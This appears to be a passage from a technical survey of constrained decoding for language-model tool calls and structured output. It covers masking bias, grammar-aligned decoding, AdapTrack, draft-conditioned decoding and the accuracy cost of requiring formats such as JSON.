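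Qi then compared two ways of preventing calls to nonexistent functions. In the constrained version, a program inserts the beginning of the JSON, followed by whichever available function name the model gives the highest probability. The model then writes the arguments without constraint. In the other version, the prompt ends with "Function:", so the model has to start its reasoning with a function name and the main arguments.

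| Correct calls (%) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 44.0 | 40.5 |
| – with constrained name | 47.5 | 58.5 |
| 32 tokens of reasoning | 64.0 | 82.5 |
| – with constrained name | 62.5 | 63.5 |
| Function named first | 64.0 | 83.0 |
| 16 tokens of reasoning | 71.5 | 84.5 |

For the larger model, naming the function first scored 19.5 points higher than constraining the name. This is weak evidence about constrained decoding in general. Without a constraint, the larger model named a nonexistent function in fewer than 1% of tasks, so restricting the names could have had little effect. Yet the constrained version gained 18 points without reasoning and lost 19 with it. The inserted text must have caused most of both changes, and Qi also attributes the loss to it. In the constrained version with 32 tokens of reasoning, every failure was in the arguments, and some outputs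 contained no usable arguments. A mask for the full schema would have blocked those outputs.

Qi describes having the model name the function first as a structural guarantee against calls to nonexistent functions. No final call used a nonexistent function, but the naming step produced an invalid name in 0.5% of tasks for the smaller model and 1.5% for the larger one. A prompt makes such errors rare but does not rule them out. Sixteen tokens of ordinary reasoning also led to slightly more correct calls.

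### Diffusion models, and what goes wrong in valid calls

Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, worked with a different kind of model, the diffusion language model. It starts with a row of blanks and predicts the tokens for all of them at once. It keeps some predictions, usually the most confident ones, turns the rest back into blanks, and repeats this until the text is complete.

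The usual token check fails here because it assumes the text is written from left to right. Suppose two blanks must form a number. Both `1.` and `.1` are valid, so a full stop can go in either blank, but a model that fills the blanks independently may write `..`. Dang and Ermon turn the schema into a finite-state machine and use it to compute the probabilities of complete valid texts. On 200 leaderboard tasks, this raised the time per task from 24.3 to 25.4 seconds.

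They tested two models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, with calls written as JSON or as Python. On the live tasks, always taking the most probable tokens unless the table says otherwise, the results were:

| Model and format | Valid without constraint (%) | Correct without constraint (%) | Correct with constraint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-7B, JSON | 86.7 | 63.9 | 71.5 |
| Dream-7B, Python | 36.0 | 22.4 | 69.7 |
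| Dream-7B, JSON, random sampling | 31.2 | 22.3 | 69.0 |
| LLaDA-8B, JSON | 89.5 | 59.6 | 65.6 |
| LLaDA-8B, Python | 74.5 | 50.3 | 64.0 |

The constraint made every call valid, yet about 30% of Dream's calls and 35% of LLaDA's were still wrong. Dang and Ermon give three examples from Dream:

- A user asked for the weather in Yosemite National Park and added that it is in Mariposa, California. The model gave the location as "Yosemite National Park, Mariposa, CA", but the reference accepts only "Mariposa, CA". Many weather services would probably have understood the model's version.
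- A user asked for an air conditioner to be set to cool mode. The model set the fan to `HIGH` and the temperature to 24, though the user had mentioned neither. The reference has the fan at `MID` and no temperature.
- A user asked for the sales tax on a purchase in San Francisco. The model supplied the state but left out the county and city, which are optional in the schema and affect the tax.

The paper also quotes the leaderboard's results for ordinary models, including 84.0% for Llama-3.1-8B on the experts' tasks. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, the same model got only 55.5% on simple functions, which should be among the easiest. The prompts or scoring in that test probably lowered all its scores.

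Apart from mismatches in wording like the Yosemite call, the errors that remain fall into four groups:

| Error | Example | What the schema leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong existing function | calculating final speed when the user wants displacement | which function does the job |
| Invented value | an air conditioner temperature of 24 | whether anyone supplied the value |
| Omitted optional argument | sales tax without the city | whether the argument matters for this request |
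| Wrong default | fan speed `HIGH` instead of `MID` | which permitted value is the normal one |

Developers can prevent many wrong defaults by leaving the affected arguments out of the model's schema and setting them in their own code. The other three groups depend more on the conversation.

### A missing order number

A constraint can also cause an invented value. Suppose a shop's assistant has this function:

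```json
{
  "name": "cancel_order",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_number": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{8}$"}
    },
    "required": ["order_number"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

A customer writes "Please cancel the order I placed yesterday", and the conversation contains no order number. If the constraint covers the whole reply and allows only a call to this function, generation goes as follows:

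1. The call has to begin with `{"order_number": "`.
2. The mask now allows only digits. If the model gave them a total probability of 2%, because it would rather ask for the number, the mask multiplies the probability of each digit by 50.
3. After eight digits, the mask allows only the end of the call. The result might be `cancel_order(order_number="10482233")`.

A call with an invented order number is valid and looks just like one with a real number. If the number doesn't exist, the shop's software returns an error, but if it belongs to another customer, the assistant may cancel that person's order. FANTASE's rule for closing brackets has the same effect. In Dang and Ermon's test, the prompt tells the model to point out missing parameters, but a constraint that allows only calls prevents it from doing so.

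Changing the type to `["string", "null"]` solves the problem at step 1. The mask then allows either a quotation mark or `null`, and the program can ask the customer for the number whenever it receives `null`. The developer can also let the model reply in ordinary text, or add a tool like `ask_user(question)`. These options help only if the model uses them. ToolSandbox, a benchmark described in *Agent-Reflex*, tests this with tasks that the model cannot solve and should ask about.

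### Lists from live data, checks and retries

If the customer has logged in, the program can look up their open orders and permit only those order numbers and `null`. The model then cannot invent an order number, though it can still pick the wrong order, as in the air conditioner example, where `HIGH` was a permitted fan speed. None of the three studies tested lists filled from live data. The lookup and a new grammar for each request should add little time, since a trie for a short list takes only milliseconds to build.

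A program can also check the finished call against the conversation. *RGFC* (Garimella, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage checker. It checks that the function is on the list, then that the argument names fit the schema, and then that the values appear in the user's request. Text must match whole words, ignoring capitals, and numbers must match exactly. This search should take well under a millisecond, and it would catch the invented order number.

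Exact matching also flags correct values. In the stock example, the user says "execute a transaction" and the right call contains `Buy`, a word that isn't in the request. *CONFETTI* (2025), a benchmark of conversations, instead has a language model judge whether the context supports each value. A judge can recognise rewording, but in a live service it would add a second model call. For the order number, a database query is a better check, because it can confirm that the order exists and belongs to the customer.

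If a check fails, the model can try again. Garimella and colleagues tested this on six small models. Each model had up to 15 attempts at each call and was told only that its previous attempt had failed. The share of calls that passed the checker rose from 43.8% to 58.6%, but agreement with the expected calls, measured by an F1 score between 0 and 1, rose only from 0.51 to 0.54. Retrying used seven to eight times as many tokens.

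Most of the repairs fixed errors that a mask would have prevented. On the leaderboard's tasks, the share of outputs that named a listed function rose from 65.9% to 99.0%, while the pass rate for supported values rose only from 50.1% to 65.5%. The paper also reports better pass rates when the model is told which requirement it broke, but I would not be surprised if those figures contained an error.

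Its scores for supported values under this kind of feedback all differ by exact multiples of 0.065 across datasets and model families, which is very unlikely for measured averages.

Retries work better when the model receives a real error message. *Switchcraft* reports that, in the leaderboard's simulated conversations, 12% to 45% of correct turns included recovery from a failed call, depending on the model. But an invented share price or another customer's order number may cause no error. Each retry also adds at least one model call, which takes another 1.2 seconds in the earlier 60-token timing example.

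### When a constraint raises call accuracy

With greedy decoding, masking the tokens that the grammar forbids cannot change a call that was already valid, as long as the grammar accepts the model's spacing and field order. The most probable token is allowed at every step, so the decoder picks the same tokens as it would without the mask. Masking therefore cannot raise accuracy by more than the share of unmasked calls that broke the schema.

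The results fit this limit. When Dream wrote Python, 64% of its calls were invalid and the constraint added 47 points. When it wrote JSON, 13% were invalid and the constraint added 8 points. Llama and Mistral made no invalid calls, and the constraint added nothing. The limit is less strict for diffusion models, because Dang and Ermon's method also changes the order in which the model fills the blanks.

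A constraint achieves more of its possible gain when the model could already produce the right call. Dream's accuracy in Python rose by about three quarters of its share of invalid calls, while Qwen3-8B's rose by about a third. Dream could already write many of the same calls correctly in JSON, so the constraint mostly had to correct the format. Developers can estimate the benefit for their own model by running it without a constraint and counting the invalid calls. If 2% of the calls break the schema, a constraint can add at most 2 percentage points of accuracy.

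## How masking distorts the model's choices: AdapTrack and draft-conditioned decoding

A mask ensures that the call is valid, but it may not be the valid call the model gave the highest probability. At each step, the mask blocks only tokens that cannot lead to a valid call. The decoder may therefore write part of an invented name before the mask blocks the next token, and it must then finish with a documented name that begins the same way.

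### One invented name

Suppose a shop's documentation contains the functions `create_item` and `list_items`, but the model's favourite is `create_order`, which doesn't exist:

| Name | Model's probability | With a mask | Conditioned on validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| `create_order` (undocumented) | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| `create_item` | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| `list_items` | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.75 |

For simplicity, each name has two tokens. The first is `create`, with probability 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, or `list`, with probability 0.3. The mask allows both because each begins a documented name. After `create`, the model gives `_order` a probability of 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86, and `_item` about 0.14. The mask blocks `_order` and rescaling raises `_item` to 1, so `create_item` ends up with the whole 0.7.

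The last column compares whole names. Without `create_order`, the remaining probabilities add up to 0.4, and dividing each by 0.4 gives 0.25 and 0.75. A program could get this result by letting the model write freely and discarding invalid names until a valid one appears. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) calls this the simplest unbiased method. It takes an average of 1/0.4 = 2.5 attempts here, but would take 100 if only 1% of the model's outputs were valid.

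So the mask makes `create_item` the most likely call, although the model rated `list_items` three times as likely. `create_item` is still the right call if the user wanted to add a product and the model only got the name wrong. Conditioning on validity keeps the model's odds between valid calls, which helps only if those odds are good.

Beam search can avoid the problem if it keeps both beginnings and ranks the finished names by the model's original probabilities, because 0.3 is higher than 0.1. If it ranks them by the rescaled probabilities, it picks `create_item` again.

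In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked Mixtral-8x7B for a binary string that ends in 1, and about 90% of its outputs did. They then used a mask to enforce a grammar that accepts only `00000` and the five-digit binary strings that start with 1. The share ending in 1 fell to 30%, because about half of the strings started with 0 and could then only become `00000`.

### Feasible mass and the size of the distortion

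The feasible mass *Z*, the total probability of the allowed tokens, determines how far the mask moves the model's probabilities. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities, weighted by the new ones. Rescaling divides the probability of every allowed token by *Z*, so the ratio is always 1/*Z*:

$$
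D(x) = \sum_{a \in V(x)} \tilde{P}(a \mid x)\,\ln\frac{\tilde{P}(a \mid x)}{P(a \mid x)}
= \sum_{a \in V(x)} \tilde{P}(a \mid x)\,\ln\frac{1}{Z(x)} = -\ln Z(x).
$$

If the model gives all its probability to allowed tokens, the distortion is zero. In the earlier choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, *Z* was 0.30, so the distortion was 1.20. If *Z* is 0.01, the distortion is 4.6.

The distortions add up over a whole text, and *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* calls the sum a "projection tax". For the shop's functions, masking adds no distortion at the first step. At the second, it adds ln 7, or 1.95, after `create` and none after `list`, so the average is 0.7 × 1.95 = 1.36. Conditioning on validity adds only −ln 0.4, or 0.92, the minimum for any method that produces only valid names. The total distortion from masking is therefore larger than necessary, even though masking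 makes the smallest possible change at each step.

The excess arises because masking scales up some valid calls more than others. It divides the probability of each call by the product of the *Z* values along that call's path, which is 1/7 for `create_item` and 1 for `list_items`. Conditioning divides both by 0.4. The two methods agree when the product is the same for every valid call, as in the Celsius example, where masking removes all the blocked probability in a single step.

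### Distortion and correctness

By a standard inequality, masking can change accuracy by at most √(*D*/2), where *D* is the total distortion and invalid outputs count as wrong. A total of 0.02 allows a change of at most 10 percentage points, but at a total of 2 the limit reaches 100 points and no longer constrains accuracy. Forcing a single opening brace to which the model gave a probability of 1% is enough to push the total past 2.

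A large distortion can also do no direct harm. If the opening brace is the only allowed token, every valid call starts with it, so forcing it doesn't favour one call over another. It may still do indirect harm, because the model has to continue from text it was unlikely to write. Low feasible mass can also mean that the model was more likely not to make a call.

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* reports a correlation of 0.71 between feasible mass and correct answers on maths problems. Under the paper's method, the 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models had the largest increases in feasible mass but the smallest gains in accuracy, 6 points each. This is nearly the opposite of the paper's claim that the models whose feasible mass rose most also gained most in accuracy. When a 3-billion-parameter model wrote five drafts, choosing among them by feasible mass gave 47%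 correct answers, compared with 50% for a majority vote.

### Tokens the model would not have chosen

A constraint can distort the output even when it leads to the right characters. A program that inserts forced text may split it into unusual tokens, like `summa` and `ry` in SGLang's example, or stop in the middle of a token. Suppose the documentation contains only `list_items` and `list_orders`, and the program inserts the shared beginning, `list_`. A model that normally writes `list` and then `_items` now has to write `items` after a separate underscore.

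A mask causes similar trouble if it only considers tokens that fit inside one grammar symbol. Many tokens span several symbols, such as a space plus a quotation mark, or a closing brace plus a comma. In *Guiding LLMs The Right Way*, Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2024) call these bridge tokens and measure what happens without them. Mistral 7B solved school maths problems in JSON format:

| Method | Correct answers (%) |
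|---|---|
| No constraint | 41.5 |
| Mask without bridge tokens | 30.8 |
| Mask with some bridge tokens | 10.0 |
| Mask with all bridge tokens | 41.8 |
| Fixed template (Guidance) | 34.5 |
| Guidance with flexible spacing | 40.3 |

Allowing some bridge tokens was worse than allowing none. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that the missing tokens pushed the models into odd spacing, and that Llama-2 couldn't write a list with more than one object without the relevant ones. The loss disappeared when every bridge token was allowed. These models are old, and the small effect in Asadulaev's newer test suggests that the problem may now be less serious.

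Token healing repairs the boundary between inserted text and generated text. The program removes the last inserted token and lets the model choose any token that starts with the removed characters. If the inserted text ends with a colon, for example, the model can replace it with a token that contains both the colon and the quotation mark after it. Token boundaries earlier in the inserted text don't change.

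### Grammar-aligned decoding

A decoder would choose correctly between `create` and `list` if it knew how likely each was to lead to a valid name. Park and colleagues call this probability expected future grammaticality. For a beginning *x*, let *c(x)* be the probability that the model would complete it validly without any mask. The exact rule for the next token is

$$
Q(a \mid x) = \frac{P(a \mid x)\,c(xa)}{\sum_b P(b \mid x)\,c(xb)}.
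$$

Here *c* is 1/7 for `create` and 1 for `list`. The products are 0.7 × 1/7 = 0.1 and 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, and dividing each by their sum gives the correct probabilities, 0.25 and 0.75. Ordinary masking is equivalent to using this formula with every *c* above zero rounded up to 1.

Computing *c* exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations, which is infeasible for long texts. Their algorithm, adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures (ASAp), estimates it from earlier outputs:

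1. Set *c* to 1 for every beginning that the mask allows.
2. Generate a complete text, choosing each token with the formula above.
3. Work back from the end of that text, subtract the probability of the tokens that the mask blocked, and store the lower values of *c*.
4. Generate another text for the same prompt with the new values.

If the first output is `create_item`, the program records that *c* is 1/7 after `create`, and the second output is sampled with the right probabilities. But the first output comes from ordinary masking. A tool-calling program usually needs only one call per prompt, so it would have to generate extra calls just to improve the estimate.

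Park and colleagues generated 2,000 outputs per problem with Mistral-7B on 36 problems in program writing and sentence analysis. On most problems, ASAp's outputs moved closer to the right distribution, though sometimes very slowly. On one problem, ASAp produced 1,588 correct programs and ordinary masking produced 12. On another, ASAp produced 69 and masking produced 363, because masking's distortion happened to favour a good answer. Overall, the two methods solved almost the same problems. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp has to discover each error separately, and the number of possible errors can grow exponentially with the length of the text.

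Another approach, sequential Monte Carlo, corrects the bias by generating many candidates at once and multiplying each candidate's weight by the feasible mass at every step. Suppose a mask produces ten candidates, seven starting with `create` and three with `list`. After reweighting, the `create` candidates have a total weight of 7 × 1/7 = 1 and the `list` candidates have a total of 3 × 1 = 3, which again gives 25% for `create` and 75% for `list`. Princis et al. (2025) note in *TreeCoder* that this method runs well in parallel on graphics chips but takes more memory. They also describe a method that repeatedly rewrites part of a finished text.

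According to *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026), speculative decoding under a grammar has the same bias.

### AdapTrack: going back

*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) corrects the model's choice while the model is still writing. In the paper's example, the model has to write a function that calculates the rank of a matrix using version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. It gives the highest probability to `matrix_rank`, but this version no longer has that function, and the current name is `linalg.matrix_rank`.

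| Function | Valid | Model's probability (%) | With a mask (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `matrix_rank` | no | 57.44 | 0 |
| `linalg.matrix_rank` | yes | 19.21 | 20.12 |
| `matrix_power` | yes | 0.20 | 57.70 |

The decoder writes `matrix_`, and the mask then blocks `rank`, which had a probability of 99.59% at that point. The most likely result is `matrix_power`, which multiplies a matrix by itself and has nothing to do with its rank. AdapTrack proceeds as follows:

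1. It assumes at first that every allowed beginning will lead to valid text, as ASAp does.
2. It adds a token under the mask and measures how much probability the mask has blocked.
3. It lowers its estimates for all the earlier beginnings and recalculates the probability of each token already written.
4. It keeps each earlier token with a probability equal to the new value divided by the old one. Otherwise, it goes back to that point and picks a different token.
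5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the call is complete.

In the matrix example, the probability of `matrix` falls from 60.46% to 0.55%, so AdapTrack keeps it less than 1% of the time. In the shop example, the probability of `create` falls from 0.7 to 0.25, so AdapTrack keeps it with a probability of 0.25/0.7, or about 0.36. The final probability of `create_item` is then 0.7 × 0.36, or about 0.25, which is the correct value.

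The correction covers only the blocked tokens that AdapTrack has encountered. If `list` also led mostly to invented names, AdapTrack couldn't correct for that until it had tried `list`. The paper's proof therefore guarantees the right odds only between texts explored during decoding.

### Old and new versions of a library

To test AdapTrack, Li and colleagues used 419 functions from version 1 of TensorFlow, another machine-learning library. Version 2 still offers them under longer names, so `losses.mean_pairwise_squared_error` became `compat.v1.losses.mean_pairwise_squared_error`. The prompt named the function but not the library version. Only the constraint contained the list of names valid in that version. The figures show how often the model's most probable answer exactly matched the right name:

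| Exact matches (%) | Old version: none / mask / AdapTrack | New version: none / mask / AdapTrack | Real code: none / mask / AdapTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 61.6 / 66.1 / 80.2 | 7.2 / 18.4 / 54.9 | 21.7 / 35.6 / 49.3 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 62.5 / 65.6 / 83.3 | 6.0 / 11.0 / 50.6 | 18.9 / 31.1 / 41.9 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 72.8 / 74.0 / 83.5 | 1.7 / 10.3 / 45.4 | 15.9 / 29.8 / 41.4 |
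| CodeLlama Python 7B | 59.9 / 66.4 / 83.3 | 11.9 / 21.2 / 60.9 | 19.6 / 34.4 / 46.8 |

With the new version, an ordinary mask scored 5 to 11 points higher than unconstrained decoding, and AdapTrack added another 35 to 40. The models evidently gave the longer names some probability but rarely reached them, because a plausible first token had already started a different continuation. The last column covers 1,000 GitHub files that use these functions in their longer form. On those files, AdapTrack scored 11 to 14 points higher than the mask.

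The new-version test suits AdapTrack unusually well. The models had to guess the version, so their low unconstrained scores are a poor measure of their ability. In ordinary tool calling, the prompt contains the documented names, which should already make the right name more likely. These tests did not include a comparison between AdapTrack and an unconstrained model with those names in its prompt.

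AdapTrack needed about 20% more forward passes than the mask with the old version and about 60% more with the new one. With the new version, Qwen2.5 Coder's average rose from 5.0 passes to 7.9. At 20 milliseconds per pass, that would add about 60 milliseconds per function name. The paper reports no running times, so the time spent updating the estimates and returning to earlier text is unknown. Going back at most two to eight tokens produced most of the gain.

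On 36 problems from Park and colleagues' study, AdapTrack's outputs were also closer to the right distribution than those of ASAp or ordinary masking.

### A constraint that is too strict

On general programming tasks in TypeScript, AdapTrack almost always did better than masking, but it sometimes did worse than no constraint at all. On one benchmark, CodeLlama 7B solved 48.7% of the tasks without a constraint, 45.9% with a mask and 47.7% with AdapTrack. Li and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the constraint, which rejected some valid programs, and backtracking can't recover those.

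*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem with a checker from the same earlier work on TypeScript. The checker rejects programs that mention a function before defining it, even though doing so is legal and common. The model must then continue with text it gave a low probability, and it may ramble until it reaches the time or length limit. Qwen-2.5-32B solved 82.3% of the tasks without the constraint and 72.3% with it.

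In a separate test with syntax rules, a constraint that accepted all valid text improved correctness by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter one. Constraints that wrongly rejected some valid text reduced correctness by up to 97%. Tool schemas are much simpler than TypeScript, but ToolDec's rule against numbers starting with 0 is the same kind of mistake. Developers can look for such mistakes by running known valid calls through the checker before using it as a mask.

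### Draft-conditioned decoding: writing freely first

AdapTrack helps when the model starts down the path to an invented name. Feasible mass can also be low because the model would naturally begin with ordinary prose, while the constraint demands an opening brace. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* deals with this by changing the prompt before applying the mask:

1. The model writes a draft without any constraint. It can reason, plan or answer in ordinary text.
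2. The program adds the draft to the prompt.
3. The model writes the final output under the usual mask. A smaller model can do this step.

In one example, the model has to solve 3(2*x* − 1) = 81 for *x* and output a JSON object with a single answer. Under a mask it answered 27, the value of 2*x* − 1, but with a draft it correctly answered 14. The draft makes the JSON format more likely, but it also gives the model space to work out the second step, so the example doesn't show that lower distortion led to the correct answer.

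The tests used maths and logic problems, not API calls. An answer had to be correct and in the required format. The table gives the results on school maths (GSM8K) and competition maths (MATH500), with the extra running time measured on MATH500:

| Model | GSM8K: mask → draft (%) | MATH500: mask → draft (%) | Extra time over mask (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.2 → 39.0 | 6.0 → 19.8 | 36 |
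| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.4 → 73.9 | 15.0 → 38.2 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 73.2 → 84.5 | 33.4 → 46.8 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.6 → 91.3 | 43.6 → 52.8 | 13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.9 → 83.0 | 28.6 → 35.0 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.4 → 95.2 | 47.6 → 58.6 | not reported |

The smallest models gained most, up to 25 points, but the largest still gained 9 to 11. Part of the gain comes from generating more text. When the draft and final answer together had the same token limit as the masked answer alone, the gain on MATH500 was 9.4 points for the 1-billion-parameter model, 3.4 for the 1.5-billion and 3.6 for the 8-billion.

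Another test compared the method with a reasoning model, DeepSeek R1 Qwen 1.5B, which reasons freely before it answers. It scored 63.2% without a constraint, 51.2% with a mask on the answer only, and 62.6% when its output served as a draft. This suggests that a separate second attempt helps even when the model has already reasoned freely. But a different model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, wrote the second attempt, which may explain part of the difference.

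The paper highlights that the draft adds 13% to the 7-billion-parameter model's time, which is the most favourable of its four measurements. That percentage is also relative to decoding with a very slow mask. The model took 9 seconds to complete all of MATH500 without a constraint, 94 with a mask, and 107 with a draft and a mask. If the mask added almost no time, the draft would add a much larger percentage. At 20 milliseconds per token, a 100-token draft would add 2 seconds to a 60-token call that takes 1.2 seconds.

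Short drafts would use less compute, but they did little for maths. With the 8-billion-parameter model, drafts of up to 256 tokens raised accuracy from 28.6% to 29.2%, and it took 1,024 tokens to reach 34.8%. Tool calls may work with shorter drafts. In Qi's experiment, 32 tokens of reasoning were enough to eliminate nearly all wrong choices between existing functions.

The second step rarely corrects a wrong draft. It did so at most 3.3% of the time in the four models tested for this. When the draft was correct, the final answer was correct only 73% to 84% of the time, which is low for a step that mostly copies the draft. This may be because maths answers often contain backslashes, which have a special meaning in JSON. Most tool arguments wouldn't have this problem.

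A draft could even make the error in the shop example more likely. If the draft names `create_order` as the next function to call, the model will probably give `create` a higher probability in the second step, and the mask will again turn the call into `create_item`. Listing the documented functions in the prompt before the draft should make this less likely, and a program could check the names in the draft before the model writes the call.

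## The accuracy cost of asking for a format: the Format Tax experiments

A mask can distort a model's choices, but developers who want JSON usually ask for it in the prompt too, and that request alone can change the answer. Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about how much requiring a format reduces accuracy, and about whether the request or the mask causes the loss.

### The dispute

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave language models maths problems, puzzles and classification tasks. The models answered in plain text, in JSON as instructed in the prompt, or in JSON mode, a setting meant to produce valid JSON. In one puzzle, Last Letter, the model gives the last letters of four names, so the answer for "Ian Peter Bernard Stephen" is NRDN. In one classification task, the model chooses a diagnosis from 49 diseases.

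| Correct answers (%) | Plain text | JSON requested | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, school maths | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Last Letter | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, school maths | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, Last Letter | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Last Letter | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, diagnosis | 41.6 | 60.3 | 84.9 |

Field order explains part of the collapse on Last Letter. In JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not inform the answer. A mask that fixes the field order would prevent this. When Tam and colleagues used OpenAI's API to enforce a full schema on GPT-4o mini, its scores on three reasoning tasks stayed within 3 points of its plain-text scores, and its Last Letter score was higher.

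In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt replied for .txt, which develops Outlines and therefore has an interest in the result. Kurt objects that the plain and JSON conditions used different prompts. One JSON-mode prompt told the model to use "the tool" without naming a tool, describing any fields or mentioning JSON. Kurt also objects to treating JSON mode as constrained decoding, and to using a second model to extract the answers. On one set of recorded replies, the measured share of correct answers was 57% with that model, 35% with a strict text pattern and 61% with a more flexible pattern.

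Kurt then reran three tasks with Llama 3 8B. With a constraint, accuracy rose from 77% to 78% on school maths, from 73% to 77% on Last Letter and from 41% to 44% on a puzzle about swapped objects. The Last Letter gain was about six of 150 questions, and the constraint also required exactly four capital letters, so it restricted the answer as well as the format. Because both Last Letter runs used the same JSON prompt, they suggest that the constraint did no harm, but they do not measure how asking for JSON affects accuracy.

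### Separating the request from the mask

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, measured the two effects separately by comparing three conditions:

1. The prompt contains only the task, and the model answers freely.
2. The prompt also asks for a format and shows its grammar and some examples, but no mask enforces it.
3. The prompt is the same as in condition 2, and a mask enforces the format.

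Only the prompt changes between conditions 1 and 2, and only the decoder changes between 2 and 3. If *A* is the accuracy in each condition, the total loss is

$$
A_1 - A_3 = \underbrace{(A_1 - A_2)}_{\text{request}} + \underbrace{(A_2 - A_3)}_{\text{mask}}.
$$

The Format Tax experiments tested six open and four closed models with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The tasks were 500 competition maths problems, 198 graduate-level science questions, 500 logic puzzles and 500 writing assignments.

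For the open models on the three reasoning tasks, requesting a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and adding the mask lowered it by another 1.6. The request therefore accounts for about 70% of the loss. Lee and colleagues also tested each of the 72 combinations of model, task and format for statistical significance, and found a significant effect in 39. In 36 of these, the request alone had a significant effect, and in 12 of those 36 the mask had one too. In the other 3 of the 39, only the mask had a significant effect.

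Since most tool calls use JSON, its results matter most here. These are averages over the three reasoning tasks and several versions of the prompt:

| Model | Plain answer (%) | JSON requested (points) | JSON requested and enforced (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1 | −6.8 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | −8.3 | −12.1 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | −2.0 | −2.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7 | −5.3 | −9.1 |
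| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9 | −5.9 | −7.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | −2.2 | −3.1 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9 | −5.9 | −3.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8 | +4.7 | +1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | +1.5 | +1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | +1.9 | +4.3 |

The mask lowers accuracy more in some settings than it does on average. On maths in JSON, asking for the format lowered the open models' accuracy by 6.6 points, and the mask lowered it by another 4.3. The backslashes in maths answers may again explain some of the difference.

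Lee and colleagues counted correct answers even when the format was broken. This suits a study of reasoning, but it leaves out the main benefit of a mask, which is valid output. The mask raised the share of the open models' JSON outputs that were valid from 65.0% to 96.2%, and the remaining 3.8% probably reached the length limit. A program that can read only valid JSON would have failed on about a third of the unmasked outputs, including some with the right answer.

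Asking for a format seems to reduce accuracy mainly by changing how much the model writes. In 71% of the comparisons, the formatted answer was shorter than the plain one, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Correct answers turned into wrong ones most often where the length changed most. Of the correct plain answers, 24.1% became wrong when the prompt asked for a format, and 25.9% did when a mask also enforced it. The models sampled their answers at random, so some would also have changed between two plain runs.

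### A mask without a request

Results are worse when the prompt leaves out the format and the mask alone enforces it. Lee and colleagues excluded this combination because it produced incoherent text. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) tested it on school maths with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The share of answers that were both correct and valid was 52% for Llama 3.1, 33% for Qwen 2.5 and 15% for Gemma 2.

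With detailed prompts and no mask, the same models reached 84% to 87%. A program by Galeone and colleagues wrote these prompts, revising them repeatedly in response to the model's errors. The researchers did not combine these prompts with a mask, so the result shows how much the prompt matters but doesn't show that a mask is harmful once the prompt is good. Many failures with a simpler prompt were trivial. For example, GPT-4o scored zero because it put its JSON inside a Markdown code block, although about 96% of its answers were correct.

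### Exceptions and recent closed models

A few open models scored higher with a format, mostly because of problems with their plain-text answers. SmolLM3-3B scored 22.9% on the four-choice science questions in plain text, below the 25% expected from guessing, so almost any change could help. In plain text, OLMo 3.1 32B guessed the answers to 16% of the logic puzzles without any reasoning. A format with a required reasoning field prevented this.

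Among the closed models, only GPT-5 nano, the oldest of the OpenAI models tested, clearly lost accuracy when the prompt asked for a format. The other three stayed level or improved, sometimes by a lot on logic puzzles. Lee and colleagues attribute these gains to better reasoning, since the fixed fields seem to guide the models through the steps of a puzzle. Nobody outside the companies knows whether training on structured output made these models more robust. Four small or fast models from three companies are too few to establish a general rule.

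The mask can still reduce accuracy sharply in a model that loses little from the request alone. On maths problems in XML, GPT-5.4 nano lost 2.7 points when it was only asked for the format, but 59.4 when a mask also enforced it. The model filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of a result. It had no such problem in JSON, and Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained it mainly on JSON.

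### Reasoning first and formatting second

If the loss comes from reasoning and formatting in the same text, separating them should restore the accuracy. Lee and colleagues tried two ways to separate them. In the two-pass version, the model answers in plain text without knowing about the format, and a second call rewrites the answer in that format. In the other, the model reasons in hidden text before it writes the formatted answer.

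| Compared with one pass and no hidden reasoning | Two passes | Hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average change (points) | +6.8 | +9.2 |
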